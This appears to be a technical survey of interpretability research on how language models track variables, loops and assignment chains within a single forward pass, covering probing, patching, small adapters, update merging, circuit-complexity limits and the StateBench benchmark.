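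In loops, the starting value matters more than the number of iterations. The share resolved was 63.1% for loops that start from zero and 19.5% for those that start from 1 or 2. Adding up `i` from zero always gives 1, 3 or 6 after two, three or four iterations, and a model could easily have memorized these sums from its training data. This may also be why results don't get steadily worse with more iterations.

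The hardest arithmetic programs combined a loop with a branch, going through a list and updating a total according to whether each item passed a test. Only 14.4% of these programs were resolved. Adding two unused inputs to each function reduced the share of function-call programs resolved from 37.1% to 22.8%.

### Trying to restore lost answers

If the model had an answer and lost it, restoring the earlier hidden state should help. Chen and colleagues tested this on about 50 overprocessed programs per family. They took the hidden state from the first layer where both tests were right and blended it into the hidden state two layers later, with weights of 30% and 70%. The model then gave the right answer in 47.8% of cases on average, ranging from 36.7% for function calls to 67.3% for value tracking. Completely replacing the later hidden state worked in only 10.4% of cases.

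These rates are hard to interpret. The same blending left only 60% to 96% of resolved programs correct, depending on the family, so it disturbs the model considerably. The experiment also restricted answers to digits. In a related sample of 112 overprocessed programs, 28 had originally produced non-digit answers, so this restriction alone could have corrected some of them.

For unresolved programs, the researchers took the hidden state from the first layer where the probe was right and blended it into one of layers 24 to 26. This gave the right answer in 22% to 38% of cases, while at least 84% of resolved programs stayed correct. But some of the unresolved programs counted as corrected may have been right before the intervention. Among programs where the tests were never right together, the model had already answered between 11% and 41% correctly, depending on the family.

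Another experiment moved hidden states into a new prompt that asked for the value of `x`. States from the first layer where both tests succeeded produced the correct answer in 20% to 44% of cases, compared with 3% to 18% for states from two to eight layers earlier. Much of that difference comes from how the layer was chosen, since a nearly identical test had already succeeded there. States from two to four layers later did at least as well, at 27% to 51%, which is better evidence that the information persists.

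Chen and colleagues also looked for the layer where a wrong digit overtakes the right one. In 65 of 82 overprocessed programs, the wrong digit took the lead permanently in layers 22 to 27, most often at layer 22. They then removed the part of attention's output that favored the wrong digit over the right one. This corrected 17% to 19% of the 53 programs where attention appeared responsible, while removing a random direction corrected none. Late attention therefore causes some of the errors in this model, but most remained after the removal. In the Llama and DeepSeek models, the feed-forward components were mainly responsible.

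### Loops and their unrolled versions

Unrolling the loop at the start of this section means writing `b = a + 2` and `a = b - 4` three times. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 35.5% of loops were resolved but only 28.0% of unrolled programs, even though unrolling gives every iteration its own tokens, which should make the program easier to follow.

Loops had an advantage only in some programs. With two iterations, the unrolled programs did better, at 46.1% against 36.2%. Programs that counted the items above a threshold did about equally well in both forms. Most of the overall difference comes from programs that repeat `a, b = b, a + 1`, where 33.5% of loops and 14.6% of unrolled programs were resolved. One possible reason is that the number of iterations is written in the loop. Two iterations of this update always add 1 to both variables, so a model can skip most of the computation if it has the number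 of iterations. In the unrolled version, it would first have to count identical lines.

Chen and colleagues compared 107 pairs of these two-variable programs to find where the two forms diverge. The programs in each pair went through the same values and differed only in form. The model processed both versions almost identically up to layer 21. After that, the correct digit's logit rose higher in the loop version, and the difference peaked at 2.76 in layer 26. The feed-forward components accounted for this difference, while attention slightly reduced it.

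They then copied outputs from the loop version into the unrolled version, using 70 pairs where the unrolled answer was wrong:

| Output copied | Logit gap closed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| Feed-forward, layer 26 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention, layer 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| Feed-forward, layer 26, from a random program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

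The transplant can close most of the gap yet correct few answers because the gap measures only the right digit's logit, and a wrong digit's logit can still be higher. The random program closed 29.5% of the gap, about half as much as the matched loop did at the same layer, so part of the effect does not depend on the particular calculation. The matched loop also has the same answer as the unrolled program, so its late outputs may contain that answer. The experiment therefore locates the difference between the two forms but does not explain why the loop is easier.

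Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, partially unroll loops to test whether models predict the same output for equivalent programs. They keep the loop but move its last one or two iterations into separate lines after it. In the example, the loop would run twice, followed by one copy of its body. A model that followed the execution should give the same answer for both versions. If its answer changes, the late-layer difference is one possible cause, but Chen and colleagues traced that difference only in fully unrolled programs with two variables.

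### Differences between models

Larger models did better overall. In the Qwen2.5-Coder series, the share resolved rose from 18.9% at 0.5 billion parameters to 50.3% at 14 billion, and for function calls it rose from 7.5% to 48.7%. The share of loops resolved, however, fell from 35.5% at 7 billion to 26.4% at 14 billion. Extra training on code helped most with loops. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B resolved 17.9% of them, about half as many as the code version, but it did better at value tracking, with 80.6% against 70.8%.

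Chen and colleagues emphasize that the interval between the first decodable and the first usable layer spanned 24% to 42% of the layers in every model they tested. The doubts about early decodability apply to all 16 models. In Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama-7B, context-stripped decoding also reached at most 17% to 20% accuracy on arithmetic and function calls, so chance probably strongly affects where the interval ends.

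The ranking of the models also holds outside the benchmark. On 200 problems from CRUXEval-O, where models predict the output of short Python functions, accuracy generally rose with size within each series. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 50.5% and Llama-2-7B scored 17.5%.

### Evidence on loop counters

No study seems to have decoded a loop counter iteration by iteration. Chen and colleagues probed only for the program's final answer, not for the counter or a variable's value after a particular iteration. *Refit the Probe* decoded a running state, but each update in its tasks had its own position in the input.

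The closest analogy is counting letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The 10,000 prompts were divided equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same number, typically 1, regardless of the prompt. Yet linear probes found information about the count in early and middle layers. Patching showed that components in the last layers, mainly feed-forward ones, lowered the right answer's score.

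This resembles the overprocessed programs, and the probing was stricter in one respect, since no word occurred in both the training and test sets. But counting letters doesn't require iteration, because all the letters are available at once and a model can add them up in any order. In a loop, the second iteration needs the result of the first. Datta and colleagues probed for the total, so their results don't show whether a model keeps a running count.

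A direct test needs a loop that neither the probe nor the model can replace with a formula. One option is to look up each value in a list:

```
t = [3, 4, 0, 1, 2]
a = 2
for i in range(3):
    a = t[a]
print(a)
```

Here `a` goes from 2 to 0, 3 and 1. If the generator shuffles the list for every program, a linear probe can't work out these values from the numbers in the text alone, though it could still guess one of the five. The experimenter would train separate probes for the value after each iteration, at every token from the end of the loop body onward. If the model computes the iterations in order, the 0, 3 and 1 should become decodable in successively later layers. Patching the 0 with another value should then change the answer to match.

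## Measuring how many steps one forward pass can follow

Chen and colleagues' loops, branches and calls differ in more than length, so their results don't say how many steps a model can follow. A cleaner test uses chains of assignments that only copy, such as the two in this program:

```
k = lamp
r = fish
m = k
t = r
w = m
h = t
print(w)
```

The answer is "lamp". A model can find it by going from `w` to `m`, from `m` to `k`, and from `k` to the noun. Each lookup uses one line of the chain, so a three-line chain takes three steps. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) measures models on programs of this kind and counts the line with the noun as part of the chain. Counting only the links between variables would give a length of two for the same program, so lengths from different papers may need converting.

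### Choosing the chains and the score

If a program had only one chain, the model could print the only noun in it without following any assignment. With *c* competing chains, picking one of the nouns at random is correct only 1/*c* of the time. The chains should be about equally long, because otherwise the model might pick the noun from the longest one, a shortcut that Wu and colleagues guarded against.

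With only two chains, a model can find the answer by ruling out the wrong one, a shortcut that is less useful with three. Jin and colleagues saw signs of this shortcut in a model they had adapted to long chains. When they stopped each line from attending to earlier lines of the other chain, accuracy on 24-line chains fell to 34%. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was still choosing systematically but often chose the wrong chain.

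The experimenter must also choose how to score the answers. Choice accuracy compares the model's scores for the chains' nouns and ignores all other tokens. Exact accuracy requires the right noun to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, so it also penalizes a model that follows the chain but starts its answer with another token, such as a quotation mark. The difference can be large. Ouro-1.4B, one of the models Jin and colleagues tested, had an exact accuracy of 3% on one-line chains. Four solved examples in the prompt raised this to 100%, but the model still could not reliably follow more than 3.3 lines. Choice accuracy is therefore better for comparing models not trained on the task, though guessing raises it much more.

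### Calculating reach

Reach is the longest chain that a model follows with at least 80% accuracy. On programs with three chains, Qwen3-8B had a choice accuracy of 83.5% for three lines, 54% for four and 41.5% for five. It crosses 80% between three and four lines, and a straight line between those two results gives the point:

```
reach at 80% = 3 + (83.5 - 80) / (83.5 - 54)   = 3.1
reach at 50% = 4 + (54 - 50)   / (54 - 41.5)   = 4.3
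```

The decimals come from drawing that line, since chain lengths are whole numbers. They are also imprecise. Each accuracy comes from 200 programs, so the 95% confidence interval for the 83.5% runs from about 78% to 88%. That uncertainty alone means the 80% crossing could be anywhere from 2.9 to 3.2.

A model that guessed among the three nouns would be right a third of the time. If a model either follows the chain or guesses blindly, the share of programs in which it follows the chain is:

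```
corrected = (accuracy - 1/3) / (1 - 1/3)
```

| Lines in the chain | Choice accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 97% |
| 3 | 83.5% | 75% |
| 4 | 54% | 31% |
| 5 | 41.5% | 12% |

The correction matters most for low thresholds. An accuracy of 80% means the model follows the chain 70% of the time, but 50% means it does so only 25% of the time. Applying the thresholds to the corrected figures gives a reach of 2.8 lines at 80% and 3.6 at 50%. The same results can yield a reach from 2.8 to 4.3 lines, so a reach means little without its threshold and the number of chains. With two chains, 80% accuracy means the model follows the chain only 60% of the time.

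### Reach in pretrained models

Jin and colleagues tested thirteen models from the Qwen3, Llama, OLMo-3 and Gemma-3 families. All were base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. Reach ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. The table shows choice accuracy on three chains for seven of the models. Its last column, explained below, comes from a separate probing experiment.

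| Model | Layers | 2 lines | 3 lines | 4 lines | Reach | Last readable line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 50% | 41% | 29% | 1.4 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 81% | 49% | 32% | 2.0 | 4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 95% | 69% | 38% | 2.6 | 3 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 99% | 68% | 43% | 2.6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 98% | 83.5% | 54% | 3.1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 94% | 94% | 69% | 3.6 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 100% | 96% | 69% | 3.6 | 4 |

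Reach grows slowly with model size within a family, and more layers don't guarantee a longer reach. OLMo-3-32B has twice as many layers as OLMo-3-7B but the same reach. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 292 billion parameters and 43 layers, had a reach of 4.0 lines. Its accuracy was 42% at six lines and 38% at eight, not far above guessing.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits with English facts instead of code. Models were given chains of facts about entities with invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, and had reasoning turned off. Kimi answered 99% of questions that needed three facts, 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. Interpolating as before gives a reach of 4.0. DeepSeek did no better than guessing on questions that needed five or more facts. At least one current model has a longer reach, since *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*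 reports perfect accuracy on lookups of up to ten steps without written reasoning.

Jin and colleagues also tested looped transformers, which send their activations through the same layers several times within one forward pass. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and was trained with four loops. On three chains, its reach after one to five loops was 0, 1.6, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.2 lines. Ouro-2.6B has twice as many layers per loop and did only slightly better, reaching 2.7 lines after five loops. Huginn, which repeats a four-layer core, reached 1.4 to 1.6 lines on two chains whether it ran the core 8, 16 or 32 times.

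Looping can help much more when the training requires it. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studies looped models trained specifically on chains of facts. Models trained with a fixed number of loops solved chains of up to 15 steps. When the number of loops varied during training, the longest solved chain grew with every loop and reached 25 steps, the longest length tested, after ten loops.

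### Where the chain stops

To find where pretrained models stop following a chain, Jin and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which of two chains a line belongs to. The probes read the hidden state at the variable on the right of the equals sign. The researchers called a line readable if the probe was right at least 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then counted readable lines from the top of the chain, stopping at the first unreadable one.

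In the thirteen models, the last readable line was the third, fourth or fifth. In Qwen3-8B, line 3 became readable after layer 9 and line 4 after layer 17, but the remaining layers made no further lines readable. Extra loops didn't help either. Ouro-1.4B never reliably got to line 5 in six loops, and Huginn never got to line 4 in sixteen. A model can't always use a line that is readable. Llama-3.2-1B had three readable lines but answered only half of the two-line programs correctly.

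Jin and colleagues changed the noun in a program and patched in hidden states from the original. In Qwen3-8B, the patch worked mainly at the noun's own line until about layer 32 of 36, and then mainly at the final token. The model first determines which noun to output and copies it only at the end, without passing it from line to line. A probe for the noun on line 3 might therefore find little even when the model is about to answer correctly. In Wu and colleagues' small model, the digit itself did move along the chain.

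The model also follows part of the chain at the final token. When Qwen3-8B answered a five-line program correctly, it resolved the last one or two references there, starting with the nearest. It only had to get back to a line that already encoded which chain it belonged to. Both hypotheses about straight-line code are therefore partly right, because the model follows part of the chain as it reads the program's lines and the rest at the query.

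The model follows the chain at the final token within a short range of layers. By one measure, a reference on the queried line loses most of its effect at its original position over about seven layers, in models with 16 to 64 layers. After that range, the network continues to compute but no longer follows the chain. In the three models tested, blocking the final token's attention to the assignments in the layers between that range and the late copying changed accuracy by at most two percentage points.

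### Training a small adapter

The researchers then changed Qwen3-8B very slightly. They inserted an adapter at the input to layer 14 and trained only that, leaving all the original weights frozen. It is a form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to adapt a model by training a small number of added parameters. For each token's hidden state *h*, it computes:

```
new h = s·h + B(A h)
```

*A* reduces the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state to 8, *B* expands those 8 back to 4,096, and *s* is a single number that stayed very close to 1. The adapter therefore has 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 1 = 65,537 trained parameters, about eight for every million in the model. It works on each token separately, so it can't move information between lines.

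Training took 1,200 steps with 16 programs each. The programs had two chains of up to 20 lines in level order, meaning that all the first lines come first, then all the second lines, as in the program above. A penalty discouraged the adapter from changing the model's predictions on ordinary text. The table gives exact accuracy by chain length:

| Chains and order | Adapter | 4 lines | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
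|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, level order | No | 57.5% | 44.5% | 25.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Two, level order | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99% |
| Two, randomly interleaved | Yes | 99.5% | 95% | 89.5% | 82% | 76.5% |
| Three, level order | No | 48.5% | 15.5% | 8% | 8% | – |
| Three, level order | Yes | 97% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 58% | – |

Other training runs scored between 94.7% and 97.5% on 24 lines. An adapter trained on chains of up to 40 lines scored 98% at 40 lines and 88% at 48, giving it a reach of 50.

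The rise from 15.5% to 99% overstates how much better the model became at following chains. Always printing one of the two nouns at random would score 50%, but the original model scored far lower because it often printed something else. An adapter at layer 26 raised exact accuracy on 24 lines to 54.5%, apparently just by teaching the model to answer with one of the nouns. So nearly half of the gain could come from the answer format. The rest, from about 50% to 99%, is improvement in following the chain.

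Comparing the reach of 50 with the earlier 3.1 would also be misleading, because the 3.1 comes from three chains and the 50 from two. On three chains, the standard adapter falls from 83.5% at eight lines to 71.5% at twelve, so its reach is about 9.2. That is a threefold gain on the original test, much smaller than the sixteenfold gain implied by comparing 50 with 3.1. The threefold figure probably underestimates what an adapter can do, because this one had seen only two chains in training and exact accuracy is the stricter score.

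### How the lines pass on their chain's identity

With the adapter, the lines pass on their chain's identity much further, in what Jin and colleagues call a relay. This table shows the last readable line in 16-line programs after each layer. The bottom row shows how far up its own chain a line attends in that layer:

| Layer | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last readable line | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
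| Lines up the chain | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

After layer 20, for example, the first nine lines are readable. In layer 21, attention reaches up to six lines back, so line 13 can draw on line 7, 8 or 9. Reaching back several lines at once explains how a chain of 16 lines fits into so few layers. If each layer advanced by only one line, getting from line 3 to line 16 would take 13 layers.

A line needs some information about its ancestors to find the right line six places back. Jin and colleagues found that the lines gradually collect the names of variables further up their chain. In Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of probes in recovering these names fell from 41% at three lines up to 14% at seven lines up, compared with 3% for guessing. The information is weak for the more distant names, but it appears in the expected order.

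Blocking attention shows that the answer depends on the relay. Each line's parent is the line that defines the variable it copies. Blocking attention from each line to its parent in layers 14 to 22 reduced choice accuracy on two chains of six, eight and twelve lines to 53%, 48% and 55%, about the same as guessing. Blocking the same connections in layers 23 to 29, after the relay had finished, left accuracy at 98% or above. Blocking the matching lines of the other chain left it at 90% or above, so disrupting attention doesn't by itself explain the drop.

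The longer reads also matter, but less than the read from the parent line. In Ouro-1.4B with its own adapter, blocking attention to lines two or more places up reduced reach after three loops from 17.8 to 9.4, while blocking attention to the parent line stopped the relay completely. The researchers set the blocked weights to zero here without increasing the others, but the parent line was also necessary under the usual method of blocking.

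### The last layer where the adapter works

The adapter has to act before the relay's layers end. In Qwen3-8B, moving it from layer 20 to layer 21 reduced reach from 20.5 lines to 5.2 (21.8 to 6.5 in a second training run). Reach dropped similarly between layers 13 and 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and between layers 12 and 15 in OLMo-3-7B. An adapter placed in the later layers cannot start a relay, although those layers can continue one that began earlier.

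Jin and colleagues tried to predict this limit from the unmodified model, using the layer where patching a reference at its own position recovers less than half of its effect. They registered the prediction before testing four new models. It fell within the allowed range for three and missed by five layers for OLMo-3-32B. Across all nine models, the average error was 2.22 layers, compared with 2.27 for a rule chosen afterward, "48% of the way through". The measurement offers little practical advantage over starting near the middle and trying several layers.

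Experiments on looped models show that the adapter's position matters more than the number of layers after it. Ouro-1.4B's relay advances in layers 7 to 15 of each loop. An adapter at layer 20 that was active only in the last of four loops gave a reach of 2.6 lines, compared with 2.5 without an adapter. An adapter at layer 6, also active only in the last loop, gave 21.6 lines. The layer-20 adapter did help when it was active in every loop, because the next loop passed the activations through layers 7 to 15 again.

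Once the relay has started, extra loops lengthen it greatly, up to a point. With an adapter trained on chains of up to 40 lines, Ouro-1.4B reached 60 lines after four loops, about 146 after six and at least 160 after eight, but only 20 after twelve. Huginn reached 31 lines after eight loops and 58 after sixteen, but only 30 after 32. Both models did best with about twice as many loops as were used to train the adapter. These tests used two chains in level order, which is the easier format.

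Ordinary transformers can benefit in the same way. Jin and colleagues reran layers 14 to 22 of Qwen3-8B within the same pass, with an adapter trained for this purpose. Exact accuracy on 64-line chains rose from 34% with no repeat to 66% with one and 92% with two.

### Does the adapter release an ability or teach one?

Jin and colleagues argue that the model learned the ability in pretraining and that the adapter makes it accessible, but training the adapter may instead have taught the model something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish eliciting an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They point out that accuracy can rise in the same way in both cases, and that an inaccessible ability may look the same as an absent one.

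The small number of parameters favors the first reading. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. But the adapter has several hundred times as many parameters, and it was trained on 19,200 programs. *Bits That Count* finds that a few bits of information, sometimes from a single example, are often enough to elicit much of an existing ability. If a model is guessing between two chains, each correct answer supplies one bit, so the adapter's training supplied up to about 19,000 bits beyond the answer format. The adapter may have needed far fewer, but Jin and colleagues did not look for the minimum.

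Their experiment with earlier versions of OLMo-3-7B is more informative. They trained the same kind of adapter on three checkpoints saved during pretraining:

| Pretraining tokens | Reach without the adapter | Reach with the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 21 billion | below 2 | about 1.5 |
| 84 billion | below 2 | 10.2 |
| 336 billion | below 2 | 23.7 |

The adapter's training was identical each time, so it can't have supplied the whole ability. The model also learned something between 21 and 336 billion tokens that helped, although this didn't visibly change how many steps it could follow without an adapter. With its adapter, the earliest checkpoint could look up a single assignment with 99% accuracy, but it lacked the ability to follow a link from one assignment to another and scored only 58.5% on two-line chains.

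This doesn't prove that the later checkpoints already contained a 24-line relay, because a better-pretrained model may learn new tasks faster. Two other findings support that interpretation. Before adaptation, the attention heads that make the longest reads in Ouro barely attended beyond the parent line, so the long reads are new behavior. And when Jin and colleagues trained small looped transformers from scratch on these programs, the models also developed relays, with a similar relation between attention distance and progress. Finding a relay after training is therefore no evidence that one existed before. However, those small models trained on 7.7 million programs, 400 times as many as the adapter.

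The need for task-specific training is also evidence against the idea that the model had a general ability that was merely switched off. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each type of task, including one for MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On MuSiQue, the best adapter added 11.4 points to Qwen3-8B's score of 52.9%. Adapters transferred much better between similar formats. One trained on three chains of up to five lines in code raised exact accuracy on five-line chains from 41% to 99% in JavaScript and from 0% to 94% in English sentences. It had evidently learned more than the appearance of one kind of program, but all three formats involve the same copying.

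Most likely, pretraining provides heads that can follow one link, and the adapter's training gets them to do so repeatedly and over longer distances. The strongest evidence comes from an adapter that was active only in Ouro's first loop. Reach kept growing in the unmodified later loops, from 9.5 lines after two loops to 21.5 after three. The adapter therefore probably releases an existing ability to follow single links, but the ability to follow a long chain seems to be at least partly new. In either case, Qwen3-8B follows 3.1 lines by default, and its weights can support much longer chains after a small change.

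### Why the number applies only to copying

The number of steps a model can follow in one forward pass varies even between lookup tasks. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two connections away from a given one. Kimi, DeepSeek and Nemotron succeeded only 9% to 40% of the time, although all three could combine three facts at least 94% of the time. The connections task has many possible routes and requires the model to exclude points directly connected to the starting point, so the number of steps alone doesn't capture its difficulty.

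DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reach of 4.0 may not be enough for the example program, which has only four assignments but also requires three sums in a row. In a chain of copies, the model can leave the noun on the first line and fetch it at the end. Doing the same here would produce 3 instead of 6. The relay also requires each line to belong to one chain, whereas `c = a + b` depends on two variables. In Chen and colleagues' tests, results declined much less with increasing depth for copying programs than for arithmetic programs or nested calls that change a value.

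Jin and colleagues' programs also define each variable only once, so a name is enough to identify the parent line. The example reassigns `a`, so a model could have a reach of 50 on their programs and still answer 8.

The relay doesn't account for loops either, because it stores each line's chain identity at that line's own tokens, and all iterations of a loop share the same tokens. Running the same layers again might let a model update what it stores there, but Jin and colleagues' experiments on the line-to-line relay don't test this.

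An experimenter therefore has to measure the reach for arithmetic separately. Replacing `m = k` with a line such as `m = k + 2` keeps the chain structure, but two chains can now end in the same digit. A model could then follow the wrong chain and still be right, so the generator should discard those programs. Scoring should cover all ten digits, since a model that adds incorrectly may give an answer that belongs to none of the chains.

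## Why the number is small and what raises it

Most of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers don't advance a chain at all, and with the adapter, a single layer can advance one by several lines. These results don't fit the simplest explanation for a short reach, which is that each step uses a layer and the model runs out of layers.

### Combining updates in pairs

Each step would need its own layer if every update had to wait for the result of the one before. But two updates can merge into one before the model knows the value they apply to. Adding 3 and then doubling turns *x* into 2*x* + 6, whatever *x* is. Here, eight updates to one variable merge with their neighbors in each round:

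```
Start      x+3    2x     x-1    x+4    2x     x-5    3x     x+2
Round 1       2x+6          x+3           2x-5          3x+2
Round 2              2x+9                        6x-13
Round 3                           12x+41
```

The update on the left always applies first. The last merge, for example, puts 2*x* + 9 into 6*x* − 13, which gives 6(2*x* + 9) − 13 = 12*x* + 41. If *x* starts at 1, the result is 53. Applying the updates one at a time gives 4, 8, 7, 11, 22, 17, 51 and 53.

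Eight updates need three rounds because each round doubles the number of updates that one formula covers. Sixteen updates need four rounds, and 1,024 need ten. A transformer could do this at every token in parallel. At the last token of an update, it would first merge that update with the one before it, then merge the result with the merged pair from two updates back, then with the merged group of four from four updates back.

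The example program can be shortened in the same way. Lines 1 and 2 give `b` = 5. Lines 3 and 4 together give `c` = 2`b` − 4, which a model can work out without knowing `b`. In a second round, substituting `b` = 5 gives `c` = 6. A model that did this would print the right answer without computing the 1 that line 3 assigns to `a`. If a probe can't find the 1, the model may have taken this shorter route rather than failed to track the program. Similarly, in the loop with the shuffled list, a model can merge two lookups into one, which takes `a` from 2 straight to 3 and skips the 0.

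Merging updates is easy only if the merged update stays simple. Any sequence of additions and multiplications by constants reduces to the form *px* + *q*, so the model only has to store *p* and *q*. But an arbitrary rule for turning one digit into another needs a table with ten entries, and there are ten billion such tables.

### Two procedures for tracking rearrangements

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested whether transformers learn to merge updates. Each update is a permutation, or rearrangement, of three or five objects, and the state is their current order. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order after each of 100 permutations. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers. If it applied one permutation per layer, it would get no further than the twelfth permutation, whereas merging all 100 in pairs would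 take seven rounds.

The models learned to track sequences about as long as the ones they trained on, in one of two ways. Some merged whole permutations. Others first worked out the parity of the final order, meaning whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce, and then found the rest of the answer by merging. Parity is easy because a model only has to count the odd permutations, in any order, and a few layers can do that for the whole sequence. With three objects, knowing the parity narrows the six possible orders to three.

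Probes can tell both procedures from step-by-step tracking. If each round took exactly one layer, a probe should be able to decode this share of the 100 orders:

| After layer | One permutation per layer | Merging in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 32% |
| 6 | 6% | 64% |
| 7 | 7% | 100% |

In every model, the probes' accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, as in the last column. A second probe, for parity, distinguished the two procedures. It succeeded from an early layer onward in one group of models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the other.

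In the patching test, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original hidden states at one layer for all tokens up to a chosen point. This recovers the original answer only if information about the first permutation hasn't yet moved past that point. In models that merged whole permutations, the number of tokens the researchers had to restore grew exponentially from layer to layer, so the information was moving forward in ever longer jumps. In the parity models, restoring a medium stretch moved the answer only partway back, because the model had the right information except for the parity, which it had already computed from the changed sequence. When the change left the parity the same, both groups of models showed the same pattern.

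Probing always put each model in the same group as patching did. Chance played a large part in which procedure a model learned, since training runs that differed only in the order of the data could end up in different groups. Models that merged whole permutations generally performed better on sequences longer than those in training.

Li and colleagues describe these patterns as "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence, since a different procedure might produce the same ones. They found no sign of step-by-step tracking in any model. However, their training supplied the correct state after every update, which ordinary code doesn't do. The experiment shows that a 12-layer transformer can learn to follow 100 updates in one forward pass, but not that models pretrained on text and code do anything similar.

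### Four kinds of assignment

Merging still takes more rounds as programs get longer, while the number of layers stays fixed. Whether a transformer must eventually fail depends on what the assignments do. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides them into four kinds:

| Kind | Example | What the final value of `x` depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | The only assignment to `x` |
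| Overwrite by value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The last assignment to `x` |
| Update from itself | `x = x + 5` | The starting value and every update |
| Swap | `x, y = y, x` | Every swap, in order |

Each kind of problem includes the ones above it. The first two need only a lookup. The third needs every update. If the updates are all additions, the model can add them up in any order, but the order matters if there are swaps.

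The theoretical limits come from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. Three classes matter:

- In AC⁰, the depth stays the same however long the input is. The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and can take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ adds gates that check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on, so its circuits can count.
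- In NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Merging in pairs needs this kind of growth.

Following swaps among five or more variables is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. With only three variables, the problem is in TC⁰.

What a transformer can follow in inputs of any length depends on the idealized model used to analyze it. The most important assumptions are how precisely the transformer stores numbers and whether its attention spreads over many tokens or goes only to those with the highest score.

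| Idealized transformer | What it can follow at any length |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, a fixed number of bits per number | Write once |
| The same, with more precision inside attention | More than write once, but not all overwriting |
| Attention only to the highest-scoring tokens, with bits that grow with the logarithm of the length | Everything except general swaps |

The limit in the last row assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. If they are different, ordinary attention with that row's higher precision can't handle general swaps. Nobody knows whether it can handle every problem of the third kind. The first row depends on how the model rounds its sums, and some common ways of rounding let the model follow some overwriting too.

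The most restricted transformer cannot handle overwriting when the number of assignments is unlimited, because finding the last one requires it to distinguish more and more positions. Line 3 of the example program also overwrites a variable, but `a` has only two assignments, so the problem doesn't arise.

These results all concern a single model that must handle programs of every length, so they don't limit what a model can do on short programs. If each merge took four layers, a 36-layer model could do nine rounds of merging, enough for 512 swaps. In measurements, pretrained models follow only about three lines, and those lines just copy values. The comparison is loose because each line in these chains introduces a new variable, whereas the theory assumes a fixed number. Even so, the theoretical limits are much too high to explain why pretrained models fail on longer chains.

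### Results on StateBench

The paper also introduces a benchmark, StateBench, with programs of up to 64,000 assignments. Its generator writes a program that mixes swaps with overwriting, then makes the easier versions from it. For example, it makes the overwriting version by replacing each swap with the values it would have produced. The four versions therefore have the same number of variables and assignments in the same places. In the multiple-choice format, a model chooses among five final states, so guessing is right 20% of the time.

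The versions differ greatly in sensitivity, which the paper defines as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result. The median is 0.08 for the first two versions, 0.76 when variables are updated from their own values, and 0.75 for swaps. Sensitivity is very high for many of the Python functions in CRUXEval and very low for many others, so the harder kinds of tracking do seem to occur in realistic code.

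The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on programs of 8 to 256 assignments. At those lengths, the transformers learned to track variables that were written once or overwritten. On longer programs, they began to fail just past the training length or at about ten times that length, depending on how they encoded position. They never fully learned to track swaps, even at the training lengths.

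That last result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' models, which did learn long sequences of permutations of five objects. The training signal probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues supplied the correct state after every update, while the StateBench models were given only the final state, at the end of the program. StateBench programs can also be longer and have up to 16 variables, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a model's failure to learn a task doesn't show that its architecture can't do it.

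The paper also tested Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory at every token. It learned all four kinds at the training lengths, and the best version followed swaps up to about ten times further. Its memory lets each token build on the previous token's result within a single layer, which attention doesn't allow.

The two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo 3 and a model that combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, did well on write-once programs and scored about 90% on overwriting. On swaps, every pretrained model scored at chance at every length, even though the researchers counted only each model's best result across six wordings of the programs. So these models fail on swaps at lengths where theory allows success.

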